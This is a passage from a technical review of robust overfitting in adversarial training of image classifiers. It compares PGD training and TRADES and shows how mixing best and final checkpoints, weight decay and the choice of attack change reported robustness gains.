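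The conflict is smaller than it seems. Yu and colleagues then separated images whose loss was already small before the learning-rate cut from those whose loss became small only afterwards, and the second group caused most of the decline. Many of these images had presumably been fairly hard until then. An image with a moderate loss at epoch 100 would remain in the training set after large-loss images were removed, and the network could still memorise it later. Liu and colleagues rank images by their average loss over a whole run, so an image can be hard by their measure and still have a small loss by the end.

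Yu and colleagues suggest that as the network becomes more robust, the attack on some images becomes too weak to teach it anything useful. *Boundary Adversarial Examples Against Adversarial Overfitting* (2022) reports a ResNet-18 run in which more than 40% of the training images were in this state, with a loss below 0.5, after the first learning-rate cut.

To test their explanation, Yu and colleagues raised the loss of any image below a floor of 1.5. A loss of 1.5 corresponds to a probability of only 22% for the correct label, so the floor affected far more than the images the network classified easily. One version scaled up the small losses. The best-to-final gap under PGD-20 shrank from 7.86 points to 0.03, and final robust accuracy reached 56.87%. Under AutoAttack, however, the same final network scored 26.93%, compared with 42.08% for plain PGD training. The results support a link between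 small losses and the decline, but scaling up those losses also made the network much less robust under AutoAttack. A second version, which perturbed the weights, kept its robustness under that attack.

### An imbalance after the learning-rate cut

None of this explains why fitting one image should expose another to attack. In *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) proposed a mechanism based on non-robust features. These are patterns, often fine textures, that help identify a class in ordinary images but that an attacker can reverse within the permitted limit.

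An attack might add a faint dog texture to a training image of a cat. At a high learning rate, the network cannot fit such images individually and keeps misclassifying many of them. After the learning rate is cut, it can fit them, and it learns to associate the dog texture with the label "cat". A new photograph of a dog already contains this texture, which now counts towards "cat". The attacker only has to strengthen it, which is easier than adding a pattern from another class.

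Wang and colleagues collected attacked training images that fooled the network at epoch 60 and tested checkpoints from epoch 150 onwards on them. The later networks classified most of these images correctly if the learning rate had been cut, but fewer than 25% if it had not. Robust accuracy on test images began to fall when the learning rate was cut, regardless of the epoch, and did not fall without a cut. Larger cuts, up to a factor of 20, produced larger declines.

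The mechanism also implies that if the network often mistook attacked training cats for dogs before the cut, it should more often mistake attacked test dogs for cats afterwards. Wang and colleagues found that this relation between the two errors grew after the cut and stayed close to zero without one. This is the most specific prediction confirmed for any of the accounts, but it is not quite unique to theirs, because a boundary bent outwards around hard cat images could also take in some nearby dogs.

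The learning-rate cut cannot be necessary for the decline, since robust accuracy also fell at a constant learning rate and, on SVHN, before the first cut. These results are still consistent with a broader version of the account, in which the decline starts once training can fit the attacked images, whether because of a cut, a low initial rate or a very long run. The frozen-image experiment also suggests that the decline does not require the attack to keep responding to the network. But the frozen images could still contain misleading textures, so the experiment is not evidence against the rest of the mechanism.

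### Features shared between classes

Wei and colleagues attribute the decline to the network no longer using features that classes share. Cars and trucks both have wheels, for example, so a wheel helps to distinguish a car from a horse or a frog but also raises the network's score for "truck". Under a one-hot label, any support for "truck" on a car image adds to the loss. Early in training the loss is high and wheels help to reduce it. Later, the network can lower the loss further by relying on features that only cars have, such as the shape of the roof. An attack that disrupts those few features then leaves the network with little other evidence that the image shows a car.

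To measure this, they calculated how much each feature contributed to the score of each class on attacked test images. They then compared these contributions for every pair of classes and added up the positive similarities. The total fell from 25.6 at the best checkpoint to 9.0 at the last. It also fell in runs on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, and in a vision transformer, a different type of network.

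A small mathematical model shows why adversarial training might discard useful features. It has three classes, each with one feature of its own and one feature shared with each of the other two. When the perturbation size exceeds a threshold $\epsilon_0$, adversarial training gives the shared features zero weight, although a positive weight would raise the chance of correct classification under attack. Softer labels raise this threshold. The model describes only the end result of training, so it does not by itself produce a peak and subsequent fall in robust accuracy.

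The similarity score does not track robust accuracy throughout the run either. The score was lower at the end of the run than at epoch 10 (9.0 against 16.7), but robust accuracy was higher (42.5% against 36.9%). Other changes must therefore outweigh the loss of shared features over much of training. Wei and colleagues also attribute part of the late decline to memorisation, so their account adds to the memorisation account.

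### Where the predictions differ

The table lists what each account implies. Some entries, especially in the last column, follow from an account's reasoning, but its proponents did not state them as predictions.

| Account | Learning-rate cut | Larger training limit | More data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard images | Speeds up memorisation | Larger decline while the network can still fit the images | Effect depends on how hard the new images are |
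| Label noise | Speeds up a decline that can also occur without it | Larger decline, at least at small limits | Clearer images help; more images of the same quality carry the same share of noise |
| Small losses | Makes more losses small | Decline appears only under strong attacks | No clear prediction |
| Attack–training imbalance | Starts the decline | Decline grows, then shrinks | No clear prediction |
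| Shared features | Matters by lowering the training loss | Decline grows, then shrinks | No clear prediction |

Results at larger perturbation limits do not clearly separate the accounts. Wang and colleagues varied the limit from 0 to 20/255 and found that the decline was largest at about 10/255. They argue that a very strong attack prevents the network from fitting the misleading features. Wei and colleagues attribute the smaller decline above that limit to the network having learned fewer shared features. The smaller decline is also consistent with the hard-image account, since Liu and colleagues' theorem applies only when the network fits its training images well. Peak robust accuracy is also lower at large limits, which may explain part of the difference.

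Wang and colleagues also tried raising the perturbation limit in training only after the learning-rate cut. This reduced the decline, although a limit of 16/255 also lowered robust accuracy. The result fits their account most directly, but a stronger attack would also make hard images harder to memorise.

There is less evidence on the effect of more data. Earlier theory, which *Does Order Matter* (2026) reviews, suggests that robust learning can require far more labelled data than ordinary learning. Liu and colleagues increased the training set from the 10,000 easiest images to all 50,000 and found that the additional images helped only with early stopping. Because they added the images in order of difficulty, the amount of data and its difficulty changed together.

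Recent experiments have added detail but have not settled the cause. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) follows test images that were robust at the best checkpoint but not at the last. The final network still classified the unaltered images correctly, but with less margin against an attack. The paper attributes this to memorised noise, in line with a theorem in *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2023). In the theorem's simplified setting, a network learns part of the true pattern and memorises noise specific to each training image. Its clean test error becomes very small, while its robust test error stays at about one half or more. Wei and colleagues' 2025 results are also compatible with the observations, since a network might lose its shared features and still recognise clean images by the remaining ones.

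A more decisive test would measure Wei and colleagues' similarity score while training on only the easiest images, which removes the decline. If the score still fell sharply, the loss of shared features would not be enough to cause the decline.

### Softer labels change the peak

All five accounts give some reason to expect softer labels to help. Softer labels require less certainty on hard images, match the altered images better, penalise shared features less, and stop the loss from reaching zero. Their success is therefore weak evidence for any one account, but it has a large effect on comparisons between methods.

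Dong, Xu and colleagues tested label smoothing, which moves some probability from the correct class to the others, and temporal ensembling, which penalizes predictions that differ from a running average of the network's own predictions. Dong, Liu and Shang tested self-distillation, in which an earlier robust network of the same design supplies part of each label. The results below are for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and each gain is relative to PGD training in the same study.

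| Change | Attack | Gain at best checkpoint | Gain at final checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label smoothing | PGD-10 | 1.06 points | 3.98 points |
| Temporal ensembling | PGD-10 | 3.15 points | 9.91 points |
| Self-distillation, fixed settings | AutoAttack | 1.41 points | 4.91 points |
| Self-distillation, tuned settings | AutoAttack | 1.70 points | 7.38 points |

In every row, the gain at the final checkpoint is at least three times the gain at the best checkpoint. Most of the final gain comes from a smaller decline, and the rest from a higher peak. A researcher might soften the labels for an unrelated reason, such as reducing overconfidence, while also adding a new loss function. If they compared final checkpoints, they could then credit the loss function with several points that came from the softened labels.

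The epoch at which robust accuracy peaks can also depend on the training method. With tuned self-distillation, robust accuracy kept rising throughout training. Stopping both methods at an epoch chosen for PGD training would therefore test PGD training near its peak but self-distillation before it had finished improving.

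## How mixing best and final checkpoints changes a reported gain

If a paper compares a new method's best checkpoint with an older method's final checkpoint, the reported gain includes the older method's decline after its best checkpoint. The rest of the gain is the difference between the two methods' best scores.

Write $B$ for a method's robust accuracy at its best checkpoint and $F$ for its robust accuracy at its final checkpoint. Subtracting $B_{\text{old}}$ and adding it back gives

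$$B_{\text{new}} - F_{\text{old}} \;=\; \big(B_{\text{new}} - B_{\text{old}}\big) \;+\; \big(B_{\text{old}} - F_{\text{old}}\big)$$

The left-hand side is the reported gain. The term $B_{\text{new}} - B_{\text{old}}$ on the right compares the two methods at their best checkpoints. The other term, $B_{\text{old}} - F_{\text{old}}$, is the gap between the old method's best and final checkpoints. This part of the gain is not due to the new method, since keeping an earlier checkpoint of the old method would have recovered it.

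The gap alone can produce a reported gain. If the "new" method is the old one under another name, then $B_{\text{new}} = B_{\text{old}}$ and the reported gain equals the whole gap, which was 8.2 points in Rice and colleagues' CIFAR-10 run. A worse method also appears to be an improvement as long as its shortfall is smaller than the old method's gap.

The equation is useful only if every score comes from the same attack on the same test images. For example, the TRADES network that Zhang and colleagues released scores 56.61% under their 20-step attack but 53.08% under AutoAttack.

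### PGD training and TRADES

Rice and colleagues measured both checkpoints for PGD training and for TRADES, using Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8/255. Converted to robust accuracy, their results are:

| Method | Best | Final | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 56.8% | 48.6% | 8.2 points |
| TRADES | 55.0% | 49.4% | 5.6 points |

These four numbers allow four comparisons:

| Checkpoints compared | Calculation | TRADES's lead |
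|---|---|---|
| TRADES best, PGD training final | 55.0 − 48.6 | 6.4 points |
| Both best | 55.0 − 56.8 | −1.8 points |
| Both final | 49.4 − 48.6 | 0.8 points |
| TRADES final, PGD training best | 49.4 − 56.8 | −7.4 points |

Depending on which checkpoints are compared, TRADES is anywhere from 6.4 points ahead of PGD training to 7.4 points behind. That 13.8-point range is the sum of the two methods' gaps between their best and final checkpoints. The 6.4-point lead appears when TRADES's best checkpoint is compared with PGD training's final one. TRADES trails by 1.8 points when both methods use their best checkpoints, and PGD training's final checkpoint is 8.2 points below its best.

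If both methods are instead compared at their final checkpoints, TRADES is 0.8 points ahead, and the gap between its own best and final checkpoints accounts for the other 5.6 points of the lead. Mixing therefore accounts for at least 5.6 of the 6.4 points, and the exact amount depends on which matched comparison is taken as the standard.

The smaller differences are less certain, partly because the paper uses two implementations of the PGD attack. TRADES's best checkpoint scores 55.9% under Zhang and colleagues' released code and 55.0% under Rice and colleagues' slightly stronger code, but the paper lists the same final score, 49.4%, for both. An evaluation log in Rice, Wong and Kolter's code repository *robust overfitting* (2020) lists 49.40% for the last TRADES checkpoint under their own attack, so 49.4% should be compared with 55.0%. The choice of attack hardly affects the comparison between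 methods at their best checkpoints. PGD training also scores about a point higher under the weaker code (57.7%), so its lead over TRADES remains 1.8 points.

TRADES's best score probably comes from a different run than its final score, a shorter one with an earlier learning-rate cut. The log records the best score, 55.02%, at epoch 76, but the 200-epoch run did not cut its learning rate until epoch 100, and a network would be unlikely to score so highly before any cut. Rice and colleagues mention that the longer schedule gave a slightly better best checkpoint, which would make PGD training's lead a little smaller than 1.8 points.

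The methods' runs also differ in weight decay, a setting that pulls the weights towards zero. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) found in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* that the TRADES code uses a different amount from Rice and colleagues' PGD training. The four numbers show how mixing checkpoints changes a comparison, but not which method is better.

Rice and colleagues' experiments with an $\ell_2$ limit of 128/255 give a simpler example. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with PGD and with the cheaper single-step FGSM, using the same 200-epoch schedule for both:

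| Training attack | Best | Final |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 71.6% | 68.9% |
| FGSM | 70.8% | 68.4% |

PGD training is slightly ahead at both checkpoints, by 0.8 points at the best and 0.5 at the final. But if a paper compared the best FGSM checkpoint with the final PGD one, FGSM would appear to win by 1.9 points. PGD training's drop from best to final checkpoint is only 2.7 points here, but that is enough to reverse the ranking.

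### Early stopping hidden in a schedule

This mixing can happen without anyone picking checkpoints selectively. Zhang and colleagues' paper describes a 100-epoch run with learning-rate cuts at epochs 75 and 90, but their released code stops at epoch 76, one epoch after the first cut. When Rice and colleagues ran the full 100 epochs, the checkpoint just after that cut had the best robust accuracy. The last checkpoint from the released code is therefore, in effect, also the best one.

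The schedule that Mądry and colleagues used continues for another 100 epochs after its first learning-rate cut. If a researcher runs both programs as released and tests the last checkpoint from each, the same rule applies to both methods, but the comparison is still between TRADES near its peak and PGD training well past its peak. With Rice and colleagues' figures, TRADES would lead by the full 6.4 points.

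The lead that Zhang and colleagues originally reported, 56.61% against 47.04%, has the same form, because Mądry and colleagues' training did not stop early. But we can't divide this lead in the same way without the best score from the same PGD run. Substituting the 57.7% that Rice and colleagues obtained under the same attack code would imply a gap of 10.7 points, but that gap would include the effect of other changes between the two PGD runs. Rice and colleagues' PGD training was much more robust than Mądry and colleagues' even without early stopping, as Pang and colleagues point out.

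A short schedule can also make a method appear free of robust overfitting. Rice and colleagues used TRADES to train a ResNet-18 and a Wide ResNet, each on the 100-epoch and the 200-epoch schedule. Robust accuracy declined in three of the four runs. The exception was the ResNet-18 on the 100-epoch schedule, which they attribute to training ending early and the network's smaller capacity. Researchers who tested only that combination could have concluded that TRADES does not overfit.

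### Schedules in 21 adversarial training papers

Differences of this kind were common. Pang and colleagues collected the CIFAR-10 training settings of 21 methods from their papers and code, and found that training lasted from 30 to 300 epochs. They list early stopping of training for only two, TRADES and the version of PGD training by Rice and colleagues. The table shows a selection of the methods, with the number of epochs after the first learning-rate cut calculated from Pang and colleagues' figures.

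| Method | Total epochs | Learning-rate cuts at epoch | Epochs after the first cut | Early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 76 | 75 | 1 | Yes |
| Local linearization (2019) | 110 | 100, 105 | 10 | No |
| Training with extra unlabelled images (2019) | 64 | 38, 46, 51 | 26 | No |
| Metric learning (2019) | 80 | 50, 60 | 30 | No |
| PGD training, Mądry and colleagues | 200 | 100, 150 | 100 | No |
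| PGD training, Rice and colleagues | 200 | 100, 150 | 100 | Yes |
| Feature scattering (2019) | 200 | 60, 90 | 140 | No |
| Curriculum adversarial training (2018) | 300 | 150, 250 | 150 | No |

The number of epochs after the first learning-rate cut matters more than the total, because robust accuracy usually peaks soon after that cut. Eight of the 21 methods trained for 200 epochs, but their schedules differed. Feature scattering made its first cut 40 epochs earlier than Mądry and colleagues did, and another of the eight lowered its learning rate smoothly, with no cut.

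Among methods marked "No" in the last column, the gap between the best and final checkpoints can vary. Local linearization was trained for only ten epochs after its first learning-rate cut, so its final checkpoint may be close to its best, while curriculum adversarial training continued for 150 epochs after its first cut. The two entries marked "Yes" also differ. The TRADES code stops at a preset epoch, while Rice and colleagues chose a checkpoint by its measured robust accuracy.

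The list does not record which checkpoint each paper reported, so we cannot tell from it how many published gains came from mixing. It does show that mixing could easily happen when researchers copied a baseline score from an earlier paper or ran its code unchanged. In their own experiments, Pang and colleagues trained for 110 epochs, cut the learning rate at epochs 100 and 105, and reported the checkpoint with the best robust accuracy under PGD-10. Training ended 10 epochs after the first cut, so robust accuracy also had less time to decline.

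### What each matched comparison measures

Comparing both methods at their best checkpoints shows how robust a network each can produce when someone selects the checkpoint well. This is usually the more useful comparison for anyone who intends to use the network, because selection is cheap. In one of Rice and colleagues' ResNet-18 logs, an epoch of training took about 277 seconds, and measuring clean and robust accuracy on all 10,000 test images took about 52. On 1,000 validation images the same check would take about five seconds, or less than 2% of the training time. (Selecting on the test images themselves introduces a bias of its own.)

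Comparing final checkpoints shows how robust each method's network is after a given length of training, without checkpoint selection. A method that prevents robust accuracy from declining does well in this comparison even if its peak is no higher than before. This can be useful, for instance when monitoring robust accuracy during training takes too much compute. But removing the need to choose a checkpoint is a different benefit from making the best available network more robust.

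In the Wide ResNet example, PGD training leads when the best checkpoints are compared, and TRADES leads when the final ones are. Both results can be right, because PGD training reached a higher peak and then lost more. TRADES's final lead is only 0.8 points, though. The scores varied by 0.3 to 0.4 points over the last five epochs, and each figure comes from a single training run, so a different random seed might change the order.

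Methods can peak at different times, as PGD training and self-distillation do, so comparing them at the same preset epoch does not replace comparing their best checkpoints or their final ones. Even a change in weight decay can shift the peak. Pang and colleagues found that a WRN-34-10 with less weight decay learned faster at first but began to overfit sooner.

They checked whether this difference in timing explained the lower robust accuracy of the networks trained with less weight decay. They moved the learning-rate cuts for those networks from epochs 100 and 105 to 40 and 45, just before overfitting began. The networks reached the same clean accuracy as the one with more weight decay, but their robust accuracy was still lower, so timing alone did not explain the gap.

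### Final checkpoints from runs of different lengths

The final checkpoint's score depends on when training ends as well as on the method. One log in the *robust overfitting* repository shows the size of this effect for a ResNet-18 that Rice and colleagues trained with PGD for 110 epochs, with a single learning-rate cut after 60. All accuracies are on test images, and robust accuracy is measured under PGD-10.

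| Epochs completed | Epochs after the cut | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | 47.24% | 73.44% |
| 61 | 1 | 51.72% | 79.80% |
| 65 | 5 | 52.63% | 81.11% |
| 76 | 16 | 50.73% | 82.84% |
| 90 | 30 | 50.51% | 82.38% |
| 110 | 50 | 48.09% | 83.28% |

The learning rate stayed constant after the cut, so each row also gives the final result of a shorter run with the same settings. A researcher who trained for 65 epochs would report a final robust accuracy of 52.63%, and one who trained for 110 would report 48.09%. If they gave their procedures different names, the first would seem 4.5 points better, even though both scores come from final checkpoints.

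The second row helps explain why the TRADES schedule works so well. One epoch after the cut, this network had already gained 4.5 points and was within a point of its peak.

The "final" result of a single run can be either the last epoch or an average over the last several. In this log, the last epoch was at 48.09%, lower than the four before it. Averaging the last five epochs, as Rice and colleagues do in their tables, gives 49.2% and shrinks the best-to-final gap from 4.5 points to 3.5. A comparison that uses the last epoch for one method and a five-epoch average for the other could therefore be off by about a point.

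Giving both methods the same number of epochs removes only part of the problem. Their learning-rate cuts may come at different times, and one method may learn more slowly. If the slower method is still improving when training stops, incomplete training lowers its final score, while overfitting lowers the faster method's. Plotting robust accuracy for both methods over the whole run would reveal this, but the two final scores alone cannot.

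### Clean accuracy from the same checkpoint

Papers usually report clean accuracy beside robust accuracy, because a method can often raise one by lowering the other. Both numbers have to come from the same checkpoint, as they do in Rice and colleagues' tables of best results. In the ResNet-18 log, the highest robust accuracy was 52.63% and the highest clean accuracy after the cut was 83.28%, but they occurred 45 epochs apart. Reporting them together would overstate clean accuracy by about two points, because the checkpoint with 52.63% robust accuracy had a clean accuracy of 81.11%.

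Mixing best and final checkpoints across methods can also create an apparent trade-off. For the Wide ResNets, PGD training had a clean accuracy of 86.1% at its best checkpoint and 86.6% at its final checkpoint, compared with 84.1% and 85.0% for TRADES.

| Checkpoints compared | TRADES's lead in robust accuracy | TRADES's lead in clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES best, PGD training final | 6.4 points | −2.5 points |
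| Both best | −1.8 points | −2.0 points |
| Both final | 0.8 points | −1.6 points |

In the mixed comparison, TRADES seems to lose 2.5 points of clean accuracy and gain 6.4 points of robustness, a trade-off many users would accept. At the best checkpoints, it is behind on both measures. At the final checkpoints, it loses 1.6 points of clean accuracy and gains only 0.8 points of robustness, which is a much less attractive trade-off.

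Taking clean accuracy from the wrong checkpoint can also make a method look worse. When Rice and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with TRADES under an $\ell_2$ limit, clean accuracy fell from 84.3% at the best checkpoint to 66.1% at the end. Pairing the best robust accuracy with the final clean accuracy would therefore have understated the best checkpoint's clean accuracy by 18 points. Zhang and colleagues had not published attack settings for this limit, so Rice and colleagues chose their own, and the result may not hold for TRADES in general.

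## Does early-stopped PGD training match newer methods?

Rice and colleagues concluded in 2020 that early stopping improves PGD training as much as "virtually all recent algorithmic improvements" do. If so, the new loss functions and network designs of the preceding two years had added little beyond what a better choice of checkpoint would have given. Later tests support much of this claim, but not the part about TRADES.

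### The methods behind the claim

The main evidence is one comparison on CIFAR-10. Under the 20-step PGD attack from Zhang and colleagues' code, the best checkpoint of Rice and colleagues' PGD run had a robust accuracy of 57.7%. Zhang and colleagues had reported 56.6% for TRADES under the same attack. PGD training was ahead by 1.1 points, or about 110 test images, but its checkpoint was chosen by its robust accuracy on the same test set.

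The paper's introduction gives a closer match, 56.8% against 56.6%, and describes the attack as the same. But Rice and colleagues measured the 56.8% with their own, slightly stronger attack, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. They also describe both networks as WRN-28-10s, although Zhang and colleagues had used the deeper WRN-34-10, which would, if anything, have helped TRADES.

Besides TRADES, they named three other methods. Logit pairing penalises differences between a network's raw outputs (its logits) for paired images, such as an image and its attacked version. Feature denoising adds filtering layers inside the network. ME-Net drops random pixels from each image and reconstructs the image before classifying it. Rice and colleagues retrained TRADES themselves, but for these three they relied on published results. (They also retrained FGSM training, which doesn't claim to be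 more robust than PGD training.)

The case is uneven across the three methods they did not retrain:

- The paper they cite for logit pairing has the title *Logit pairing methods can fool gradient-based attacks*, so its apparent gains were already in doubt.
- The feature-denoising work that Pang and colleagues describe used ImageNet. Rice and colleagues only continued the training of two public ImageNet models and did not compare methods there, so their CIFAR-10 result says little about it.
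- ME-Net combined with adversarial training had a reported robust accuracy of 52.8% on CIFAR-10. Croce and Hein measured 26.3% with AutoAttack, on 1,000 test images. Early stopping was not needed to match this, since Mądry and colleagues' original network scores 44.04%.

### Early-stopped PGD training under AutoAttack

The choice of attack also matters when comparing with TRADES, because the 2020 comparison used only PGD. Under AutoAttack, the early-stopped network that Rice and colleagues released has a robust accuracy of 53.42%. It ranked fourth among the 25 CIFAR-10 networks with deterministic outputs that Croce and Hein tested at a perturbation limit of 8/255. The top three were all trained using images from outside CIFAR-10.

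Fifteen of the 25 scored below Mądry and colleagues' network, which was trained without early stopping. A few of the fifteen came from methods meant to save computation, but several came from papers that claimed record robustness. The 2020 claim that early-stopped PGD training matches newer methods is true for these methods, but PGD training would have matched them even at its final checkpoint, because their reported gains came from testing against weak attacks.

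The comparison with TRADES is hard to judge. Zhang and colleagues' released network scores 53.08% under AutoAttack, 0.34 points below early-stopped PGD training. However, Pang and colleagues list the PGD network as a WRN-34-20, twice as wide as the TRADES one. In their own PGD runs, the same doubling of width added 1.07 points.

The attack limits also differ slightly, since the TRADES score is for 0.031 and the other is for 8/255, or about 0.0314. Pang and colleagues later trained and tested TRADES at both limits and got 54.28% at 0.031 and 53.94% at 8/255, so the smaller limit raised the score by about 0.3 points. Correcting for width and limit together would put TRADES about 0.4 points ahead. Both corrections are rough, and another pair of runs could easily reverse a difference that small.

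A CIFAR-100 result in the same evaluation needs a separate warning. Croce and Hein list Rice and colleagues' CIFAR-100 network at 18.95% under AutoAttack, against a reported 28.1%. A drop of nine points would be strange for PGD training, which lost less than five on CIFAR-10. The likelier explanation is that the 28.1% belongs to the best checkpoint and that the tested network was the final one:

| CIFAR-100 network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Attack |
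|---|---|---|---|
| Best checkpoint, Rice and colleagues | 52.7% | 28.1% | PGD-10 |
| Final checkpoints, Rice and colleagues | 54.1% | 21.4% | PGD-10 |
| Network tested by Croce and Hein | 53.83% | 20.57% | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy |

Both of the tested network's accuracies are much closer to those of the final checkpoints than to those of the best one. Dong, Liu and Shang's last CIFAR-100 checkpoint had a similar AutoAttack score (19.75%), which fits the same interpretation.

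The 18.95% then became a baseline. Gowal and colleagues give it as the previous record for CIFAR-100 without extra data and report 30.03% for their own network, which they had stopped early. If the older figure does come from a final checkpoint, about half of that 11-point lead could be the old network's best-to-final gap. (Most of the rest could come from size, since the new network was a WRN-70-16.)

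### The weight-decay reanalysis

Pang and colleagues found it odd that early-stopped PGD training matched TRADES. TRADES's released code also stops training early, so its new loss should still have given it a lead. They looked for other differences between the two implementations and found three.

The important one is weight decay, which enters each update of the weights like this:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\big(\nabla_\theta \ell + \lambda\,\theta\big)$$

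Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ is the weight decay. Rice and colleagues had trained with $\lambda = 5\times10^{-4}$, while TRADES's code uses $2\times10^{-4}$, the value in Mądry and colleagues' code. Rice and colleagues also tested larger values, going up from $5\times10^{-4}$ by factors of ten, but they never tried $2\times10^{-4}$.

The programs also differ in their use of batch normalisation layers, which rescale the values inside a network to a standard mean and spread. Rice and colleagues built their training attacks in train mode, where the layer uses the mean and spread of the current batch of images. Zhang and colleagues built theirs in eval mode, where it uses running averages from earlier batches. The remaining difference is the attack's random starting point, which is drawn from a uniform distribution in one program and a Gaussian in the other.

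Pang and colleagues then trained WRN-34-10 networks with both methods under several settings and reported results for the checkpoint with the best PGD-10 accuracy. The table gives their AutoAttack results at a perturbation limit of 8/255. The last column is calculated from their figures.

| Weight decay | Batch-normalisation mode | PGD training | TRADES | TRADES's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2\times10^{-4}$ | Train | 48.72% | 50.94% | 2.22 points |
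| $2\times10^{-4}$ | Eval | not reported | 51.54% | – |
| $5\times10^{-4}$ | Train | 52.19% | 53.83% | 1.64 points |
| $5\times10^{-4}$ | Eval | 51.93% | 53.80% | 1.87 points |

PGD training scores 52.19% and TRADES 51.54% when each uses the settings from its developers' code. PGD training's 0.65-point lead is similar to its lead in 2020. When both use the same weight decay and batch-normalisation mode, TRADES leads in all three possible comparisons, by 1.64 to 2.22 points. PGD training leads with the developers' settings because its heavier weight decay raises its score by 3.47 points, which is more than TRADES's lead at either weight decay.

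With the opposite mismatch in settings, PGD training with the lighter weight decay (48.72%) would trail TRADES with the heavier one (53.80%) by 5.08 points. The choice of weight decay can therefore change the result from a 0.65-point lead for PGD training to a 5.08-point lead for TRADES, even though every network compared is a best checkpoint.

The 0.65-point win for PGD training is less certain than the reversal. Zhang and colleagues' released TRADES network scores 53.08% at a limit of 0.031, but Pang and colleagues' version reached only 51.85% at that limit with the same architecture, weight decay and batch-normalisation mode. If their version had matched the released one, TRADES would probably have led even with its lighter weight decay.

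### How the lead varies with the network

TRADES's lead also depends on the network. These are Pang and colleagues' AutoAttack results for three sizes, all with the heavier weight decay and train mode, with the differences again calculated from their figures:

| Network | PGD training | TRADES | TRADES's lead, robust accuracy | TRADES's lead, clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 48.51% | 48.96% | 0.45 points | −2.29 points |
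| WRN-34-10 | 52.19% | 53.83% | 1.64 points | −2.03 points |
| WRN-34-20 | 53.26% | 54.22% | 0.96 points | −1.10 points |

TRADES's lead of 0.45 points on the ResNet-18 is small enough to be chance. It comes from a single run of each method, and the standard deviation between repeated runs is typically 0.1 to 0.25 points in the experiments that report it. The leads on the Wide ResNets are harder to attribute to chance. TRADES has lower clean accuracy on all three networks, and on the ResNet-18 the difference is 2.3 points, with almost no gain in robustness.

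Several other settings matter as much as the choice between PGD training and TRADES. Each row below shows one change to PGD training on a WRN-34-10, starting from the version that scores 52.19% under AutoAttack. The table also includes the switch to TRADES for comparison.

| Change | Effect on AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|
| Weight decay lowered to $1\times10^{-4}$ | −5.76 points |
| Adam, another optimiser, in place of gradient descent with momentum | −5.67 points |
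| Weight decay lowered to $2\times10^{-4}$ | −3.47 points |
| Eval mode for building attacks | −0.26 points |
| Learning rate raised gradually over the first 10 epochs | −0.23 points |
| Softplus, a smooth activation function, in place of ReLU | +0.51 points |
| Label smoothing of 0.2 | +0.81 points |
| Network twice as wide | +1.07 points |
| TRADES in place of PGD training | +1.64 points |

TRADES gives the largest gain in the table, but a bad choice of weight decay or optimiser causes a loss two to three and a half times as large as that gain. Papers often mention these settings only briefly, if at all.

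Other methods had the same weight-decay problem as TRADES. Pang and colleagues collected the settings of 21 methods and found that only eight used the weight decay that worked best in their own tests. The other thirteen used lighter values, $2\times10^{-4}$ for nine and $1\times10^{-4}$ for four. Comparing early-stopped PGD training with the published scores of those thirteen would tend to favour PGD training. Some of them might have gained as much as TRADES did from heavier weight decay, although two fast variants of adversarial training improved by only 1.1 and 1.4 points.

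TRADES, a method from 2019, shows how much an older method's rank can depend on weight decay. Pang and colleagues used it with the heavier weight decay to train a WRN-34-10 from five random seeds and got 53.94 ± 0.10% accuracy under AutoAttack. This was higher than every entry without extra data on the public list they used, where the previous best was 53.74%, from a network twice as wide. Rice and colleagues had similarly reported that a few changes to the training procedure brought PGD training level with newer methods.

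### A comparison with repeated runs

Gowal and colleagues ran an independent test in the same year, with their own code and a weight decay of $5\times10^{-4}$ throughout. They trained WRN-28-10 networks with PGD, TRADES and MART (misclassification-aware adversarial training), a 2020 method whose loss treats misclassified images differently from correctly classified ones. They used early stopping on validation images for all three methods and scored the chosen networks with a mixture of AutoAttack and another strong attack.

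They also repeated the experiment with 500,000 extra images from a large web collection, which a separate classifier had labelled automatically.

| Method | Robust accuracy, CIFAR-10 only | Clean accuracy, CIFAR-10 only | Robust accuracy, extra images | Clean accuracy, extra images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 50.80 ± 0.23% | 84.85 ± 1.20% | 58.41 ± 0.25% | 90.93 ± 0.25% |
| TRADES | 51.91% | 82.74% | 59.45% | 88.36% |
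| MART | 51.93% | 80.51% | 58.25% | 90.45% |

Without extra data, TRADES and MART are each about 1.1 points ahead of PGD training. With extra data, TRADES is still 1.04 points ahead, but MART falls slightly behind. Gowal and colleagues explicitly disagreed with Rice and colleagues, concluding that early-stopped TRADES is the more competitive method.

The rows do not rest on equal numbers of runs. The PGD figures are averages over ten training runs. The TRADES and MART figures each come from the better of two runs, as judged on validation images. Picking the better of two gives a small advantage. If run-to-run scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the higher of two exceeds the average by

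$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\pi}} \approx 0.56\,\sigma$$

on average. With $\sigma = 0.23$, as for PGD training, that is 0.13 points. The actual advantage should be smaller still, because validation images predict the test score only roughly. At least 0.98 of TRADES's 1.11 points would therefore remain, about four times the spread between PGD runs. But nobody can read TRADES's own spread from a single figure, and MART's deficit of 0.16 points with extra data is too small to interpret.

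### Why a PGD test can hide the lead

Gowal and colleagues also scored their networks with PGD-40, using a loss based on the margin between the correct class and the strongest wrong one. These results help explain why Rice and colleagues found no advantage for TRADES. The last two rows show the same training methods with a different loss for building the training attacks.

| Training, CIFAR-10 only | PGD-40 | Stronger mixture of attacks | Drop |
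|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 53.87% | 50.80% | 3.07 points |
| TRADES | 53.85% | 51.91% | 1.94 points |
| PGD training, attacks built with the margin loss | 54.72% | 48.79% | 5.93 points |
| TRADES, attacks built with cross-entropy | 54.19% | 52.76% | 1.43 points |

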